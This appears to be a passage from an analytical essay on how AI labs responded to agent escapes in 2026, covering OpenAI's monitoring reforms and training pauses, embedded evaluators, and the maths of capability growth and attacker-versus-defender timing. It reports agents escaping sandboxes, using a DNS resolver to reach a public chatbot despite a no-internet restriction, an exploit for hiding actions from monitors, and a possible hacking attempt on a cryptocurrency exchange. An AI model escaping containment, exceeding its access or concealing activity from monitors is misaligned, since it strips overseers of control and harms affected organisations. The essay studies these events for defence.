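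Earlier monitoring concentrated on the work OpenAI thought riskiest. The new system has to cover every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

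Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, because models are now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. Most of the document dates from 2023.

The next known escape came on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced these reforms. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to have no internet access while it worked on a search task. It could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical addresses, and it found a way to use the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI called this a gap in its network restrictions. The company had closed many routes but not this one, much as the 10 per cent threshold had failed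 to stop the flash crash.

Kahn concludes that the August reforms were insufficient, and as far as containment goes, that is clearly right. But OpenAI responded much faster than in July, when it took more than 11 days to begin stopping its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause must have begun on or about the day of the escape. OpenAI also disclosed the September incident within five days.

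This comparison could still change. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it. If Transluce is right, either OpenAI's monitors missed the more serious event or the company had not yet reported it. OpenAI has been searching its older records, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That suggests its monitoring before July missed a great deal.

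For the restart, OpenAI did more than block another route. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. The company had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. According to The Tribune, agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This wording doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or routes that monitors would notice, and the latter are tolerable only if somebody acts on the alert.

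Outside researchers now do some of the checking. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from 21 July to 11 August in which the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. The researchers saw internal code and documents and could question some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to act with all of their user's permissions.

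Two evaluators made these serious findings in three weeks, and the findings concern the monitors that the 30-minute rule depends on. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the findings may not describe its later state. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a summary, published 72 days after the visit ended, from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive details. In September Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators will be more useful if they can return to check repairs and can say publicly when a company has removed something important from what they publish.

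### Growth during the delay

The biggest difference from the Hungarian case is that AI systems improve while institutions are still reforming. Mongol horses were no faster in 1285 than in 1241, and Hungary's opponent was arguably weaker the second time because the Mongol empire had divided.

If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and a reform takes *D* months, the measure grows during the reform by a factor of

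2^(*D* / *d*)

One such measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May and June, AISI and Anthropic published doubling-time estimates of close to four months.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
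|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's second pause) | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 36 days (end of the July attack to OpenAI's August reforms) | 23 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 24 months (a fairly quick law) | 64-fold | about 11-fold |
| 35 months (flash crash to the price bands of 2013) | about 430-fold | 32-fold |

With a doubling time of 89 days, growth over 24 months would be nearly 300-fold. So the choice of trend matters a great deal for a law but hardly at all for a company that reforms within weeks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026, so its tests can't show whether the latest models are still on any of these trends.

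These doubling times describe the length of tasks agents can complete, not their speed or power. Nobody has shown that an agent whose horizon grows from two hours to 128 can do 64 times as much damage. But a longer horizon can make a particular defence obsolete. Suppose a skilled person needs 40 hours to break a certain protection, and today's agents have a two-hour horizon. The horizon has to grow 20-fold, which takes 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the four-month rate and 30 at the seven-month rate. If a law requiring this protection takes 24 months to pass, it would arrive about seven months after agents reach the 40-hour horizon at the faster rate, or six months before they reach it at the slower rate.

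METR's results are only a rough guide, because its tasks are tidier than a defended network and a 50 per cent chance of success may be more than enough for an attacker who can retry. Even so, reforms that name a particular technical protection will probably become outdated sooner than those that require a process, such as testing each new model against the defences before anyone runs it with tools.

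### Do defenders gain as much from AI?

Defenders use the same improving AI systems as attackers. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack. A system's owner also has some advantages over an intruder, because it can read all the code, test for months before anyone attacks, and break things without worrying about getting caught.

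If defenders test with the same model that attackers use, and test more thoroughly, most of the remaining flaws should be ones that the model has trouble finding. This argument is good while the best models are held only by companies that use them for defence, because a criminal with an older, downloadable model would be searching systems that a better model had already tested. It is weaker when a more capable model comes out, and defenders then have to test again. Such testing offered little protection in July, when most of the attacking agents ran on a model that its maker had not yet released.

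Testing that finds nearly every flaw may still not be enough to contain an AI agent. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any of which would let an agent out, and testing has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that it finds all of them is only 0.6 per cent. That rises to 37 per cent if the chance of finding each flaw is 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. Better AI can therefore help the defender greatly, but most of the benefit comes when testing is already close to perfect. Several layers of defence help sooner, because an agent then needs a flaw in each layer.

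Repairs also take time after someone has found the flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that OpenAI found during its autumn tests. An attacker could use it to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users went months without the correction. Even after the release, every organisation that relies on Brotli has to install it. AI can speed up much of this work, but an attacker needs only one organisation that has not yet installed the new version.

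Waiting for a human decision can also cancel the benefit of faster detection, even if AI speeds up the attack and the detection equally. Suppose an attack takes ten hours, and the defender needs six hours to detect it and three for a person to decide what to do. The defender responds after nine hours, an hour before the attack is complete. If AI makes both the attack and the detection ten times faster, the attack takes one hour, but the defender still needs 36 minutes to detect it and three hours to decide, so the attack succeeds. If an automatic brake cuts the decision to a minute, the defender responds after 37 minutes, in time to stop the attack.

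The advantage shifts to the defender when the attacker has to wait, for example because a bank holds transfers for 24 hours. Even the faster attack then takes 25 hours, while the defender that needs three hours to decide responds in under four. AI gives the larger advantage to whichever side has less waiting in its plan. That is often the attacker, since it has nobody to consult, but defenders can change this by automating reversible responses and requiring a delay before irreversible actions.

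Regulators have less room to do this. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, has said its software scans about 100,000 new websites a day for signs of fraud. That is more than any team of officials could read, so detection becomes far quicker. But the software can't shorten the time an official needs to hear the accused party's response, and a fraudulent site stays up until the company that hosts it takes it down.
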